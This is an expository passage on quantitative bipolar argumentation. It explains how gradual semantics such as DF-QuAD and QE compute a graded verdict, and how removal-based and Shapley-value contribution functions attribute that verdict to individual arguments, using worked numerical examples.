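# Attributing a graded verdict to individual arguments in quantitative argumentation

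## Argument graphs and how they produce a graded verdict

Quantitative argumentation, a branch of artificial intelligence research, represents a dispute as a graph whose nodes are arguments and whose links are attacks and supports. A calculation over the graph gives each argument a number for how strong it is, given the arguments for and against it. The approach descends from the abstract argumentation frameworks that Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995, which had only attacks and sorted arguments into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Later researchers added support and replaced the sorting with a grade, usually from 0 (complete rejection) to 1 (complete acceptance). Engineers have used such graphs to compare designs, and other groups have built them into recommender systems and fact-checking programs.

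Suppose a dispute over a proposal ends with the proposal receiving a score of 0.125. The person who made it, or an official who has to defend the result, may ask which argument produced that score. Attribution methods assign each argument a signed number intended to measure its influence on the score. What those numbers can mean depends on how the score is calculated, and the calculation is short enough to follow by hand.

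### The graph and its numbers

An argument graph is a finite set of arguments, each with an initial strength, and a set of directed attack and support links between them. An argument cannot both attack and support the same target. Researchers call the graph a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF) or graph (QBAG), "bipolar" because it has two kinds of links. In *How Many Properties Do We Need for Gradual Argumentation?*, Baroni, Rago and Toni (2018) defined these graphs for any ordered scale of strengths and showed that many older formalisms, including Dung's, are special cases. Work on attribution nearly always uses the interval from 0 to 1 as the scale.

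The initial strength of an argument $x$, written $\tau(x)$, is the number it has before its attackers and supporters affect it. Many papers call it the base score. It comes from outside the graph and can represent different things, such as the authority of a source or the votes an argument has received, which are Baroni and colleagues' two examples. Potyka (2018), in *A Tutorial for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation with Continuous Dynamical Systems*, uses the example of deciding whether to buy or sell shares in an electronics company, and suggests scoring each expert's opinion by that expert's record. The score is the fraction of the expert's assessments that were correct, after adding one imaginary correct assessment and one imaginary wrong one so that a short record does not count for too much. An expert with five correct assessments and two wrong ones therefore gets 6/9, or about 0.67. Freedman,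 Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, trained language models to write and score the arguments about a factual claim, and fixed the claim's initial strength at a neutral 0.5.

The final strength of an argument, $\sigma(x)$, is a number that takes its attackers and supporters into account. A gradual semantics is a rule that computes final strengths from the initial strengths and the links. The topic argument is the argument in the graph whose final strength is the verdict to be explained. A contributor is any argument whose influence on the topic is being studied. In the system Freedman and colleagues built, the topic is the claim, and two thresholds turn its final strength into "true", "false" or "uncertain".

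A final strength is not a probability, although both are measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Potyka points out that influence in these graphs runs only in the direction of the links, whereas probabilistic models usually let it run both ways. A final strength of 0.125 means that a proposal is weak after the other arguments are taken into account, not that it has a one-in-eight chance of being right.

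### From the leaves to the topic

Mossakowski and Neuhaus (2018), in *Modular Semantics and Characteristics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs*, showed that the gradual semantics in the literature share the same two steps, despite their very different formulas. The first step, aggregation, combines the strengths of an argument's attackers and supporters into a single number, which is positive if support outweighs attack and negative if attack outweighs support. The second step, influence, uses that number to move the argument's initial strength up towards 1 or down towards 0.

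The calculation starts at the leaves, the arguments that nothing attacks or supports, which keep their initial strengths. It then moves to any argument whose attackers and supporters all have their final strengths, and continues this way until it reaches the topic. Potyka (2018), in *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation*, proved that for a graph without cycles, a single pass yields the correct final strengths in time proportional to the size of the graph. Since each argument's strength depends only on what lies upstream of it, an argument with no path to the topic cannot affect the verdict. This property is called directionality, and Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*, note that every semantics with the two-step form has it.

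Two semantics recur in the work on attribution, DF-QuAD and the quadratic energy semantics (QE). *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) puts them into one template, which makes them easy to compare. Write $g(x)$ for the aggregate at argument $x$. Then in both cases

$$\sigma(x)=\begin{cases}\tau(x)+(1-\tau(x))\cdot h(g(x)) & \text{if } g(x)\ge 0,\\[2pt] \tau(x)-\tau(x)\cdot h(-g(x)) & \text{if } g(x)<0.\end{cases}$$

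The argument's strength can rise by at most $1-\tau(x)$ and fall by at most $\tau(x)$. The function $h$ determines what fraction of that maximum change occurs. The semantics differ in their choice of $g$ and $h$.

DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate", comes from Rago, Toni and colleagues (2016), in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*. With $\mathrm{Att}(x)$ for the attackers of $x$ and $\mathrm{Sup}(x)$ for its supporters, it sets

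$$g(x)=\prod_{y\in \mathrm{Att}(x)}(1-\sigma(y))\;-\prod_{y\in \mathrm{Sup}(x)}(1-\sigma(y)),\qquad h(z)=z,$$

where a product over no arguments equals 1. The products make more sense when read as what the attackers, or the supporters, leave over. Two attackers of strength 0.5 leave $0.5\times0.5=0.25$, so their combined force is 0.75. The same arithmetic gives the chance that at least one of two independent coin tosses lands heads. The initial strength then moves in direct proportion to the difference between combined support and combined attack. The "discontinuity-free" in the name refers to a fault in an earlier rule, QuAD, under which an opinion with very strong attackers and no supporters could sit at 0 and then leap to a fairly high value when Rago and colleagues added one very weak supporter.

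QE, which Potyka devised, adds where DF-QuAD multiplies:

$$g(x)=\sum_{y\in \mathrm{Sup}(x)}\sigma(y)\;-\sum_{y\in \mathrm{Att}(x)}\sigma(y),\qquad h(z)=\frac{z^2}{1+z^2}.$$

A sum over no arguments equals 0. The sum can grow without limit, so $h$ maps it to a value below 1. For example, $h(0.5)=0.2$, $h(1)=0.5$ and $h(2)=0.8$. The curve is flat near zero, so weak arguments on their own have little effect. It also never reaches 1, so no finite number of attackers can reduce an argument with a positive initial strength to 0. Potyka describes the rule in physical terms, with attackers pushing the strength towards 0, supporters pushing it towards 1, and a kind of gravity pulling it back to its initial value. The final strength is the point where these forces balance.

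*Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs* (Kampik, Potyka and colleagues, 2024), the main theoretical study of attribution, includes three further semantics. Squared DF-QuAD keeps the products but changes the second step. The Euler-based semantics keeps the sum but adjusts the initial strength with an exponential formula. Euler-based top uses the same formula but counts only the strongest attacker and the strongest supporter.

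The choice of semantics can change the verdict a good deal. *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) gives an example debate on whether AI will destroy jobs. The topic argument, that the effect on employment remains uncertain, starts with a strength of 0.5. One attacker predicts massive job losses and has strength 0.9, while two hedged supporters have strengths 0.1 and 0.2. The topic argument's final strength is 0.19 under DF-QuAD, 0.37 under QE and 0.41 under the Euler-based semantics.

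Each of these rules is open to criticism. Amgoud and Ben-Naim, who proposed the Euler-based semantics, object in *Weighted Bipolar Argumentation Graphs* (2018) that under DF-QuAD a single strong supporter can raise an argument from 0.10 to 0.991, above the supporter's own strength, even if the argument is a fallacy. Alfano and colleagues point out that under DF-QuAD an argument of strength 1 with two attackers and one supporter, all of strength 1, stays at 1 because both products are zero, even though its attackers outnumber its supporters. They also criticize QE for considering only the difference between the two sides. Two full-strength attackers reduce a full-strength argument to 0.2, and it stays there even after enough pairs of equally strong attackers and supporters are added to make the two sides nearly equal in proportion. An attribution method explains whatever final strength the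 semantics computed, so these objections apply even when the explanation is faithful.

### A worked example

The smallest graph that shows the difficulties of attribution has three arguments in a line. Kampik and colleagues (2024) use it with bare letters. Some everyday content makes it easier to follow:

- *a*, the topic: "The council should close Mill Street to cars."
- *b*, which attacks *a*: "The shops on Mill Street would lose trade."
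- *c*, which supports *b*: "Most of the shops' customers arrive by car."

All three have initial strength 0.5. Under DF-QuAD the leaf *c* keeps its 0.5. Argument *b* has no attackers and one supporter, so

$$g(b)=1-(1-0.5)=0.5,\qquad \sigma(b)=0.5+0.5\times0.5=0.75.$$

The topic has one attacker, now at 0.75, and no supporters:

$$g(a)=(1-0.75)-1=-0.75,\qquad \sigma(a)=0.5-0.5\times0.75=0.125.$$

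Under QE the same graph gives

$$g(b)=0.5,\qquad \sigma(b)=0.5+0.5\times\frac{0.25}{1.25}=0.6,$$

$$g(a)=-0.6,\qquad \sigma(a)=0.5-0.5\times\frac{0.36}{1.36}\approx0.368.$$

Both semantics lower the proposal's strength from 0.5, but by very different amounts. If the council rejected any proposal with a strength below 0.25, it would reject this one under DF-QuAD but not under QE, even though the arguments and initial strengths are the same.

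### Why the verdict does not identify its causes

The debate about AI and jobs also ends at 0.368 under QE. The two verdicts are equal even before rounding, because both topics start at 0.5 and have an aggregate of −0.6. The arguments were different, however. In the jobs debate a strong attacker outweighed two weak supporters, while on Mill Street a middling attacker was strengthened by a supporter of its own. The arguments behind a verdict therefore cannot be worked out from the verdict alone.

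The whole graph helps with attribution but does not settle it, partly because arguments can affect the proposal through other arguments. The claim that customers arrive by car (*c*) is not linked to the proposal directly. It only supports *b*, but because *b* attacks the proposal, *c* counts against the proposal too. Some of *b*'s effect on the proposal therefore comes from *c*. Whether to credit that effect to *b*, to *c* or partly to each depends on what we decide attribution should mean, which the graph does not determine.

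The effects of arguments on the same side can also overlap. Suppose a topic starts at 0.5 and has two independent attackers of strength 0.5. Under DF-QuAD, either attacker alone would lower the topic to 0.25, a drop of 0.25, but both together lower it to 0.125, a drop of only 0.375. Whichever attacker is added second seems to have half the effect of the first, although the two are identical. If both attackers have strength 1, either one lowers the topic to 0, and adding the other changes nothing. Under QE, the combined effect can instead be larger than the sum of the separate effects. Each attacker of strength 0.5 alone would lower the topic from 0.5 to 0.4, a drop of 0.1, but both together lower it to 0.25, a drop of 0.25. In both cases, there is no obvious way to divide the total drop by looking at the arguments one at a time.

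Effects can also cancel. In another example that Kampik and colleagues (2024) analyse under DF-QuAD, the topic starts at 0.5 and has one supporter and two attackers, all three with initial strength 0. A further argument, *e*, supports all three. If *e* has strength 0.5, each of the three rises to 0.5 and the topic falls to 0.375, since two attackers outweigh one supporter. If *e* has strength 1, all three rise to 1, both products become 0, and the topic finishes at 0.5, as it would if *e* had strength 0. Comparing the topic's initial and final strengths would therefore not reveal that *e* had raised all of the topic's direct attackers and supporters from 0 to 1.

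### Contribution functions

A contribution function takes an argument graph, a gradual semantics and a topic argument $a$, and gives each contributor $x$ a signed number, $\mathrm{Ctrb}_a(x)$, for its influence on the topic. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, call this an attribution function. They give the usual interpretation, in which a positive number means that the contributor favours the topic, a negative number means that it counts against the topic, and a larger magnitude means a stronger influence. For Mill Street under DF-QuAD, a contribution function would return one number for the claim about lost trade and one for the claim about how customers arrive.

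The definition leaves open whether the two numbers must add up to the fall from 0.5 to 0.125, and whether "influence" means the effect of including an argument or the effect of making it slightly stronger. Researchers have defined several contribution functions, which can give the same argument different contributions, even with opposite signs. This matters to anyone who hopes to use them on a real dispute, such as a judge reviewing a debate between AI systems. A contribution also depends on the semantics, so the numbers for Mill Street under DF-QuAD may be quite different from those under QE. Contributions measure only influence, so a large negative number for *b* would show that the claim about lost trade strongly influenced the verdict, whether or not the shops would really lose any trade.

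Most results about contribution functions assume a graph without cycles, because if a chain of links leads back to its own start, repeated updating of strengths may never settle, leaving no final strength to explain. *Convergent Semantics for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation* (Wang and Shen, 2026) has since defined semantics that settle on every graph, but they give each argument two grades, one for acceptability and one for rejectability, while DF-QuAD and QE give only one. Kampik and colleagues (2024) defend the restriction to graphs without cycles on practical grounds, arguing that in many applications the arguments already have a hierarchical or temporal order, as they do when each new argument answers an earlier one.

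## Removing an argument and recomputing the verdict

The simplest contribution function answers a question that anyone might ask about the Mill Street verdict: what would the proposal have scored if nobody had brought up lost trade? To find out, delete that argument, run the calculation again and compare the two scores. Write $G$ for the argument graph, $\sigma_G(a)$ for the topic's final strength in it, and $G\setminus x$ for the same graph without $x$ and without any link into or out of $x$. The removal contribution of $x$ is then

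$$\mathrm{Ctrb}^{R}_a(x)=\sigma_G(a)-\sigma_{G\setminus x}(a).$$

A negative removal contribution means the topic would have scored higher without $x$. The topic has no removal contribution to itself, because deleting it leaves no verdict to compare.

On Mill Street, under DF-QuAD, the actual verdict is 0.125. Without *b* (lost trade), nothing attacks the proposal, which therefore stays at 0.5. The claim that customers arrive by car, *c*, is still in the graph, but it has lost its only route to the proposal. Without *c*, on the other hand, *b* stays at 0.5 and lowers the proposal to 0.25. So

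$$\mathrm{Ctrb}^{R}_a(b)=0.125-0.5=-0.375,\qquad \mathrm{Ctrb}^{R}_a(c)=0.125-0.25=-0.125.$$

Under QE the same steps give −0.132 and −0.032. The sign also depends on the topic. If the council wanted to explain the strength of *b* instead, *c*'s contribution would be +0.25, because *c* supports *b*.

The method requires little computation. It needs one pass through the original graph and one more for each contributor, so fifty contributors require fifty-one passes. Arguments with no path to the topic can be skipped because their contribution is always 0.

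The two Mill Street contributions add up to −0.5, although the proposal lost only 0.375. The extra 0.125 is the effect of *c*, which is counted in both *c*'s contribution and *b*'s because deleting *b* also disconnects *c*. The same double counting occurs in a more realistic graph used by Kampik and colleagues (2024), which other researchers had built from film reviews on the website Rotten Tomatoes. The quality of the acting and the directing support the film, the writing counts against it, and the performances of two particular actors support the claim about acting. Together, these five arguments raise the film's score by about 0.058, to 0.85. Their removal contributions add up to 0.074, largely because the figure for acting, 0.051, includes some of the effect of the two performances.

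### Leaving out an argument's helpers

Whether this double counting is a fault depends on what the number is for. Delobelle and Villata (2019), in *Interpretability of Gradual Semantics in Abstract Argumentation*, considered it a fault. They proposed measuring impact by deletion in graphs that contain only attacks, but used plain deletion only for sets of arguments that no outside argument attacks.

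Deleting an argument can also remove the effect of its attackers, as one of Delobelle and Villata's examples shows. It uses the h-categorizer semantics, in which an argument's strength is 1 divided by the sum of 1 and its attackers' strengths. An argument *e* defends the topic by attacking one of the topic's attackers, and two further arguments, *f* and *g*, attack *e*. Deleting *e* lowers the topic's strength from 0.444 to 0.4, which suggests a contribution of 0.044. But the deletion also cuts the only paths from *f* and *g* to the topic, so 0.044 is the joint effect of all three. Delobelle and Villata's general measure therefore deletes *f* and *g* first, which raises *e* to full strength and the topic to 0.5. Deleting *e* then lowers the topic to 0.4, so *e*'s contribution is 0.1. The measure counts the effect of the attacks on *e* in the contributions of *f* and *g*.

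Čyras, Kampik and Weng (2022), in *Dispute Trees as Explanations in Quantitative (Bipolar) Argumentation*, carried both measures over to graphs with supports. They needed a way to label arguments as pro or con in dispute trees, which lay out a debate as alternating moves by a proponent and an opponent. Their version of the more elaborate measure, which Kampik and colleagues call intrinsic removal, first cuts every attack and support that targets the contributor. With $G^-_x$ for the graph after those cuts,

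$$\mathrm{Ctrb}^{R'}_a(x)=\sigma_{G^-_x}(a)-\sigma_{G\setminus x}(a).$$

In the Mill Street example, the cut removes *c*'s support for *b*. Argument *b* therefore stays at its initial 0.5, the proposal falls only to 0.25, and *b*'s contribution is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. Nothing supports or attacks *c*, so its contribution is still −0.125.

The total is now −0.375, exactly the change in the proposal's score. The same holds for any single line of arguments leading to a topic. Each intrinsic contribution compares the line up to and including one argument with the line that stops just before it, so the intermediate scores cancel when we add the contributions. This result fails once several arguments target the same argument. In the film graph, the intrinsic contributions add up to 0.054, slightly less than the rise of 0.058.

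Cutting links is safer than deleting the arguments at the other end of them, which is what Delobelle and Villata did. Suppose that *c* also attacked the Mill Street proposal directly, on the ground that the closure would inconvenience all those drivers. If we deleted *c* before measuring *b*, we would be comparing a graph that has *b* but not *c* with a graph that has *c* but not *b*. The proposal scores 0.25 in both, so *b* would get 0. If we cut only the link from *c* to *b*, the proposal scores 0.125 with *b* and 0.25 without it, so *b* gets −0.125. *Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (Al Anaissy, Delobelle and colleagues, 2025) revises the attack-only measure in this way. It gives a similar example, in which two arguments attack each other and share a target, and the original measure gives one of them an impact of 0 on that target only because of the symmetry between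 them.

The main objection to intrinsic removal is that it describes a debate that never took place. The calculation for *b* subtracts 0.5 from 0.25 and doesn't use the actual verdict, 0.125. Kampik and colleagues make this point, writing that the measure is not fully in line with the graph's "topological reality". The results can look odd. If *b* had an initial strength of 0 and drew all its strength from *c*, it would finish at 0.5 and lower the proposal to 0.25. Deleting *b* would restore the proposal to 0.5, yet its intrinsic contribution would be 0. If *b* instead started at 0.5 and had an attacker *d* of strength 1 in place of *c*, it would fall to 0 under DF-QuAD and have no effect on the proposal. Its intrinsic contribution would still be −0.25, as if *b* had not been attacked.

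Defenders of intrinsic removal can reply that its numbers make sense when read together. In the example with *d*, it gives *b* −0.25 and gives *d* +0.25 for neutralizing *b*. The two contributions cancel, which is correct because the proposal's score did not change. Plain removal gives *b* 0 and *d* +0.25, and that total does not correspond to any change in the verdict. *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (2025) repeats the complaint that plain removal also measures the impact of the contributor's own contributors.

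Čyras and colleagues were not convinced that this is a defect. As a possible defence, they suggest that an argument "absorbs" the contributions of its supporters and attackers, whose effects reach the topic only through it, but they leave the question open. The defence seems good when the aim is to find what difference an argument made to the verdict the council actually reached, since only plain removal starts from that verdict. It is poor for dividing responsibility between *b* and *c*, because part of the effect is credited to both.

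### Deleting a claim and disbelieving it

Instead of deleting *b*, we could leave it in the graph with all its links and set its initial strength to 0. Zeroing *b* in this way removes its own credence but lets *c* keep supporting it. Under DF-QuAD, *c* raises *b* from 0 to 0.5, and *b* lowers the proposal to 0.25. The actual verdict is 0.125 lower than that, so *b* accounts for −0.125. If we zero *c* instead, *b* is 0.5 and the proposal is again 0.25, so *c* also accounts for −0.125.

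On the same graph, with the same semantics, *b* therefore matters three times as much as *c*, twice as much, or exactly as much, depending on the version:

| Version | *b*, DF-QuAD | *c*, DF-QuAD | *b*, QE | *c*, QE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | −0.375 | −0.125 | −0.132 | −0.032 |
| Intrinsic removal | −0.25 | −0.125 | −0.100 | −0.032 |
| Zeroing | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.113 | −0.032 |

The three versions agree about *c* because it is a leaf. An argument with a final strength of 0 has no effect on its target in any of the five semantics that Kampik and colleagues study, so setting a leaf's initial strength to 0 has the same effect as deleting it. Zeroing and deletion can give different results only for an argument whose supporters outweigh its attackers, since only such an argument can have a final strength above 0 when its initial strength is 0.

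When *b* starts at 0, how far *c* raises it depends on the semantics. Under DF-QuAD, *c* raises *b* to 0.5. Under QE, *c* raises *b* only to 0.2 because the QE curve is flat near zero, so setting *b*'s starting score to 0 (−0.113) has nearly the same effect as deleting *b* (−0.132). Under the Euler-based semantics, an argument that starts at 0 stays at 0 whatever supports it, so zeroing an argument and deleting it always give the same result.

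Suppose the council strikes the claim about lost trade from the record. If the claim was out of order and nobody may rely on it, deletion is the right calculation, and the proposal returns to 0.5. The fact that customers arrive by car stays in the minutes but no longer affects the decision. If the council has only decided to give the speaker's word no weight, the evidence about customers is still a reason to expect lost trade. Zeroing is then the right calculation, and the proposal scores 0.25. With an approval threshold of 0.3, the proposal would pass under deletion and fail under zeroing.

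Intrinsic removal measures how much the claim would have affected the verdict by itself, if nobody had supported or rebutted it. That could interest someone assessing the speaker, but it does not give the verdict after the claim is struck.

All three versions hold the rest of the debate fixed. In a real dispute, an opponent of the closure without *b* might have used *c* to support another objection. The initial strengths also stay fixed, which is reasonable only if whoever set them judged each argument separately. If a reviewer scored *c* highly because it fitted so well with *b*, that score would no longer apply once *b* was removed.

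### Two attackers when one would have been enough

Removal fails most seriously when effects overlap completely. Under DF-QuAD, for example, a topic that starts at 0.5 and has two attackers of strength 1 ends at 0. Either attacker alone would also bring it to 0, so each gets a removal contribution of 0. Intrinsic removal and zeroing give the same result because both attackers are leaves, so all three versions attribute none of the topic's drop to any argument in the graph.

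Čyras and colleagues had already found the same problem in a simpler semantics, which subtracts the strength of the strongest attacker. They treated it as a violation of contribution existence, a formal principle that requires at least one nonzero contribution whenever the topic's strength has changed.

A strength of exactly 1 may be rare in practice, but the failure does not depend on it. Under DF-QuAD, if $n$ attackers all have strength $s$ and the topic has no supporters, each attacker's removal contribution is

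$$-\tau(a)\cdot s\cdot(1-s)^{n-1}.$$

Two attackers of strength 0.9 together lower the topic's strength from 0.5 to 0.005, a fall of 0.495, but the removal method gives each a score of only −0.045. The stronger one attacker is, the less removing the other changes the verdict.

A ranking of arguments by removal contribution can therefore be badly misleading. Suppose the topic with two full-strength attackers also has a supporter of strength 0.2. Its verdict under DF-QuAD is then 0.1. Deleting the supporter would lower the verdict to 0, so the supporter's contribution is +0.1, while each attacker's is still 0. The ranking would show only a positive influence, even though the topic's score fell by 0.4.

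QE avoids the zeros, but its scores are not much easier to interpret, because attackers of quite different strength can receive the same score, and the scores can sum to less or more than the total change. Two attackers of strength 1 lower the topic from 0.5 to 0.1. Deleting either one would raise it to 0.25, so each attacker gets 0.1 − 0.25 = −0.15. These scores sum to −0.3, while the total change is −0.4. Two attackers of strength 0.5 lower the topic from 0.5 to 0.25. Deleting either one would raise it to 0.4, so each again gets −0.15, but the sum of −0.3 is now larger in magnitude than the total change of −0.25.

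Arguments also become more redundant under QE as a debate grows. Kampik and colleagues considered a topic starting at 0.5 with up to twenty supporters, all of strength 1. A single supporter has a removal contribution of 0.25. Each supporter's contribution falls to 0.15 when there are two, 0.05 when there are three, and about 0.001 when there are ten, although the ten together raise the topic by 0.495. They note that such negligible numbers can mislead, because each supporter's proportional share is still substantial.

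One solution would be to choose a semantics under which separate effects add up. Delobelle and Villata observed that under the h-categorizer, two unopposed attackers lower a topic by 0.5 each when acting alone but by only 0.667 in total when acting together. Under the counting semantics, which scores an argument by the numbers of its direct and indirect attackers and defenders, the joint effect in the same example equals the sum, and they claimed that this is true of counting semantics in general. Al Anaissy and colleagues found a counterexample in which, by their revised measure, one argument has an impact of −0.327 and another −0.034, but the pair also has an impact of −0.327. They also pointed out that requiring additive effects rules out accrual, in which several arguments together have more or less force than their separate effects would suggest. Overlapping reasons ought to count for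 less together, so a semantics that made every effect additive would make attribution easier but represent the debate less well.

Philosophers of causation call this problem overdetermination. David Lewis's counterfactual theory starts from the idea that a cause makes "a difference from what would have happened without it", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains. A removal contribution measures that difference. The problem arises when, for example, several assassins shoot a victim at the same moment. The victim would still have died if any one of them had not fired, so on a simple counterfactual test none of the shots caused the death.

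Lewis thought such cases were unsuitable for testing a theory because people have no clear judgements about them. He worked harder on preemption, in which one assassin fires and a second, seeing this, holds back. There he could trace a chain of dependence, because the death depends on the bullet already in flight, and the bullet depends on the assassin who fired. No similar chain helps with the two attackers, because each is linked directly to the topic and neither blocks the other's attack. A contribution function also can't set the case aside as Lewis did, because it has to return a number for each attacker, and people will naturally read 0 as "no influence".

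Andreas and Günther (2022) reverse the test. They start from a model of connected neurons that leaves open which of them fire, make one fire, and ask whether the effect follows. In the overdetermined case it does, so they can count that neuron as a cause without supposing it absent. An equivalent test for an argument graph would start from the topic alone and add a single contributor. Each full-strength attacker then gets −0.5 under DF-QuAD, which reflects that either one was enough, although the two scores add up to twice the actual change. On Mill Street, however, *c* would get 0, because without *b* it has nothing to support. This test therefore misses arguments that work only through others, while deleting arguments one at a time misses those that have a substitute. Shapley values handle both cases by averaging an argument's effect over every order in which the arguments could be added.

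## Dividing the change in the verdict with Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a way to work out how much of what several people earn together is due to each of them. Suppose Ana can earn 60 a day running a market stall alone, Ben can earn 20, and together they can earn 100. Ben adds 40 if he joins Ana, and Ana adds 80 if she joins Ben. Each person's share is the average of what they add when they start the stall and what they add when they join it. This gives Ana 70 and Ben 30, which add up to 100.

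A cooperative game has a set of players and a characteristic function $v$, which gives the value of every coalition, meaning every group of players that could form. The empty coalition has value 0. Exactly one rule for dividing the value of the full group satisfies these four axioms:

- *Efficiency.* The shares add up to the value of the full group.
- *Symmetry.* Two players who would add the same amount to any coalition get equal shares.
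- *Dummy.* A player who adds nothing to any coalition gets 0.
- *Additivity.* If the values in one game are the sums of the values in two others, each player's share is also the sum of that player's shares in the other two.

Efficiency, symmetry and the dummy axiom carry over easily to arguments. Additivity is harder to justify. If a council averaged its DF-QuAD and QE verdicts, additivity would require an argument's contribution to the averaged verdict to equal the average of its contributions to the two verdicts. This is convenient but not obviously necessary. Without additivity, rules other than the Shapley value would also satisfy the remaining axioms.

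### Arguments as players

Let the players be the set $N$ of all arguments except the topic $a$, and let $n$ be their number. To find the value of a coalition $S$, delete every contributor outside it, recompute the topic's strength, and subtract the initial strength:

$$v(S)=\sigma_{S\cup\{a\}}(a)-\tau(a).$$

The empty coalition has value 0, as the definition requires, because a topic with no attackers or supporters keeps its initial strength. The Shapley contribution of $x$ is then

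$$\mathrm{Ctrb}^{S}_a(x)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{x\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{x\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change that $x$ makes when it joins $S$. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order of all the contributors, exactly the members of $S$ come before $x$. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the arguments before $x$ and $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after it, out of $n!$ orders. Kampik and colleagues write the formula in terms of deleting arguments from the full graph. Their version gives the same values because reversing an order of deletion gives an order of addition.

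The contributions always add up to the change in the verdict, and the proof is short. Take any order of the contributors, and let $v_k$ be the value of the coalition made up of the first $k$. The $k$-th contributor changes the value by $v_k-v_{k-1}$, so the changes sum to

$$(v_1-v_0)+(v_2-v_1)+\dots+(v_n-v_{n-1})=v_n-v_0=\sigma(a)-\tau(a).$$

All the intermediate values cancel. The total is the same in every order, so averaging over the orders does not change it. This property is called quantitative contribution existence, and Kampik and colleagues prove it for all five semantics they study.

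On Mill Street there are only two orders to consider. Under DF-QuAD they give:

| Order | Change due to *b* (lost trade) | Change due to *c* (customers arrive by car) |
|---|---|---|
| *b*, then *c* | 0.5 → 0.25, or −0.25 | 0.25 → 0.125, or −0.125 |
| *c*, then *b* | 0.5 → 0.125, or −0.375 | 0 |
| Average | −0.3125 | −0.0625 |

The two contributions sum to −0.375, which is the total change in the proposal's verdict. Under QE, the same steps give −0.116 and −0.016, which sum to the change of −0.132.

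The Shapley contribution of *b* lies halfway between its removal contribution (−0.375) and its intrinsic removal contribution (−0.25), because *c* is present when *b* is added in one order and absent in the other. The Shapley contribution of *c* is half of its removal contribution, because *c* has no effect when it comes first. In a longer line of arguments, the last one, $k$ links from the topic, gets only $1/k$ of its removal contribution, because it changes nothing unless all the arguments between it and the topic are already present. Shapley contributions therefore give more weight to arguments close to the topic. On Mill Street, the Shapley contribution of *b* is five times that of *c*, whereas its removal contribution is only three times that of *c*.

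The film graph shows how this can alter a ranking. Removal gives the second actor's performance a contribution of 0.0111 and the directing 0.0078. The Shapley contributions reverse the order, with 0.0058 for the performance and 0.0112 for the directing. The performance affects the verdict only in coalitions that include the claim about acting. The directing supports the film directly, and it has more effect in coalitions that lack the stronger claim about acting.

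### Redundant arguments

Under DF-QuAD, removal gives two full-strength attackers a contribution of 0 each. The Shapley formula gives them −0.25 each, because whichever is added first lowers the topic from 0.5 to 0 and the other has no further effect. The formula also corrects the ranking in the variant with a supporter of strength 0.2, where the topic ends at 0.1. The supporter adds 0.1 in every order, and the attackers share the remaining −0.5 equally. The three contributions sum to −0.4, the total change in the topic's strength.

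When Kampik and colleagues gave a topic up to twenty full-strength supporters under QE, they also computed Shapley contributions and gradient contributions, which measure how fast the topic's final strength changes as a supporter's initial strength changes. Because the supporters are identical, symmetry and efficiency settle the Shapley figure without any averaging: each supporter gets the total rise divided by their number. With the topic starting at 0.5, the formulas give these contributions per supporter:

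| Supporters | Shapley | Removal | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.080 |
| 3 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.030 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.0011 | 0.0010 |
| 20 | 0.025 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

For large $n$, the Shapley contribution shrinks roughly as $1/(2n)$, and the other two shrink roughly as $1/n^3$. With twenty supporters, each supporter's Shapley contribution is almost 200 times its removal contribution.

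The Shapley values explain where the topic's rise of almost 0.5 came from, but they would mislead a reader who wanted to know what would happen if one of the twenty supporters turned out to be false. Each supporter's contribution is 0.025, yet the verdict would fall by only about 0.0001. Likewise, removing a redundant attacker with a contribution of −0.25 would not change the verdict.

### Cost and sampling error

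An exact calculation needs the topic's strength in every possible subgraph, and $n$ contributors have $2^n$ of these. Fifty contributors would require about $10^{15}$ passes, compared with fifty-one for removal. At a millisecond per pass, the calculation would take more than 35,000 years. Arguments with no path to the topic can be left out to reduce the number of subgraphs, since their contribution is 0 by the dummy axiom. *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* treats a group of arguments as a single player, which also reduces the number of subgraphs.

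For larger graphs, Shapley values can be estimated by sampling. The procedure adds the arguments one by one in a random order, records how much each changes the topic's strength, and averages the results over many orders. Each order takes $n$ passes and gives one observation per contributor. The estimates add up to the correct total even after a single order, because the intermediate values cancel within each order. A correct total is therefore no evidence that the individual estimates are accurate.

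The standard error of an estimate, which is its typical error, equals the standard deviation of the observed changes divided by the square root of the number of orders. For one of the two full-strength attackers, the change is −0.5 in half the orders and 0 in the rest, so the standard deviation is 0.25. The standard error is 0.025 after 100 orders, 0.008 after 1,000 and 0.0025 after 10,000. Halving the standard error takes four times as many orders. On Mill Street the changes vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.0625 for both arguments, so 1,000 orders give a standard error of 0.002.

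The standard error also has an upper limit that holds for any graph. Strengths lie between 0 and 1, so a single change lies between −1 and 1 and its standard deviation cannot exceed 1. After 1,000 orders the standard error is at most about 0.032, or 0.016 for a contributor that never raises the topic's strength in some orders and lowers it in others. An estimate is within two standard errors of the true value about 95 per cent of the time. An auditor who ranks arguments by sampled contributions should report the standard errors, because two arguments whose estimates differ by less than the error may be ranked in the wrong order.

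### Attacks and supports as players

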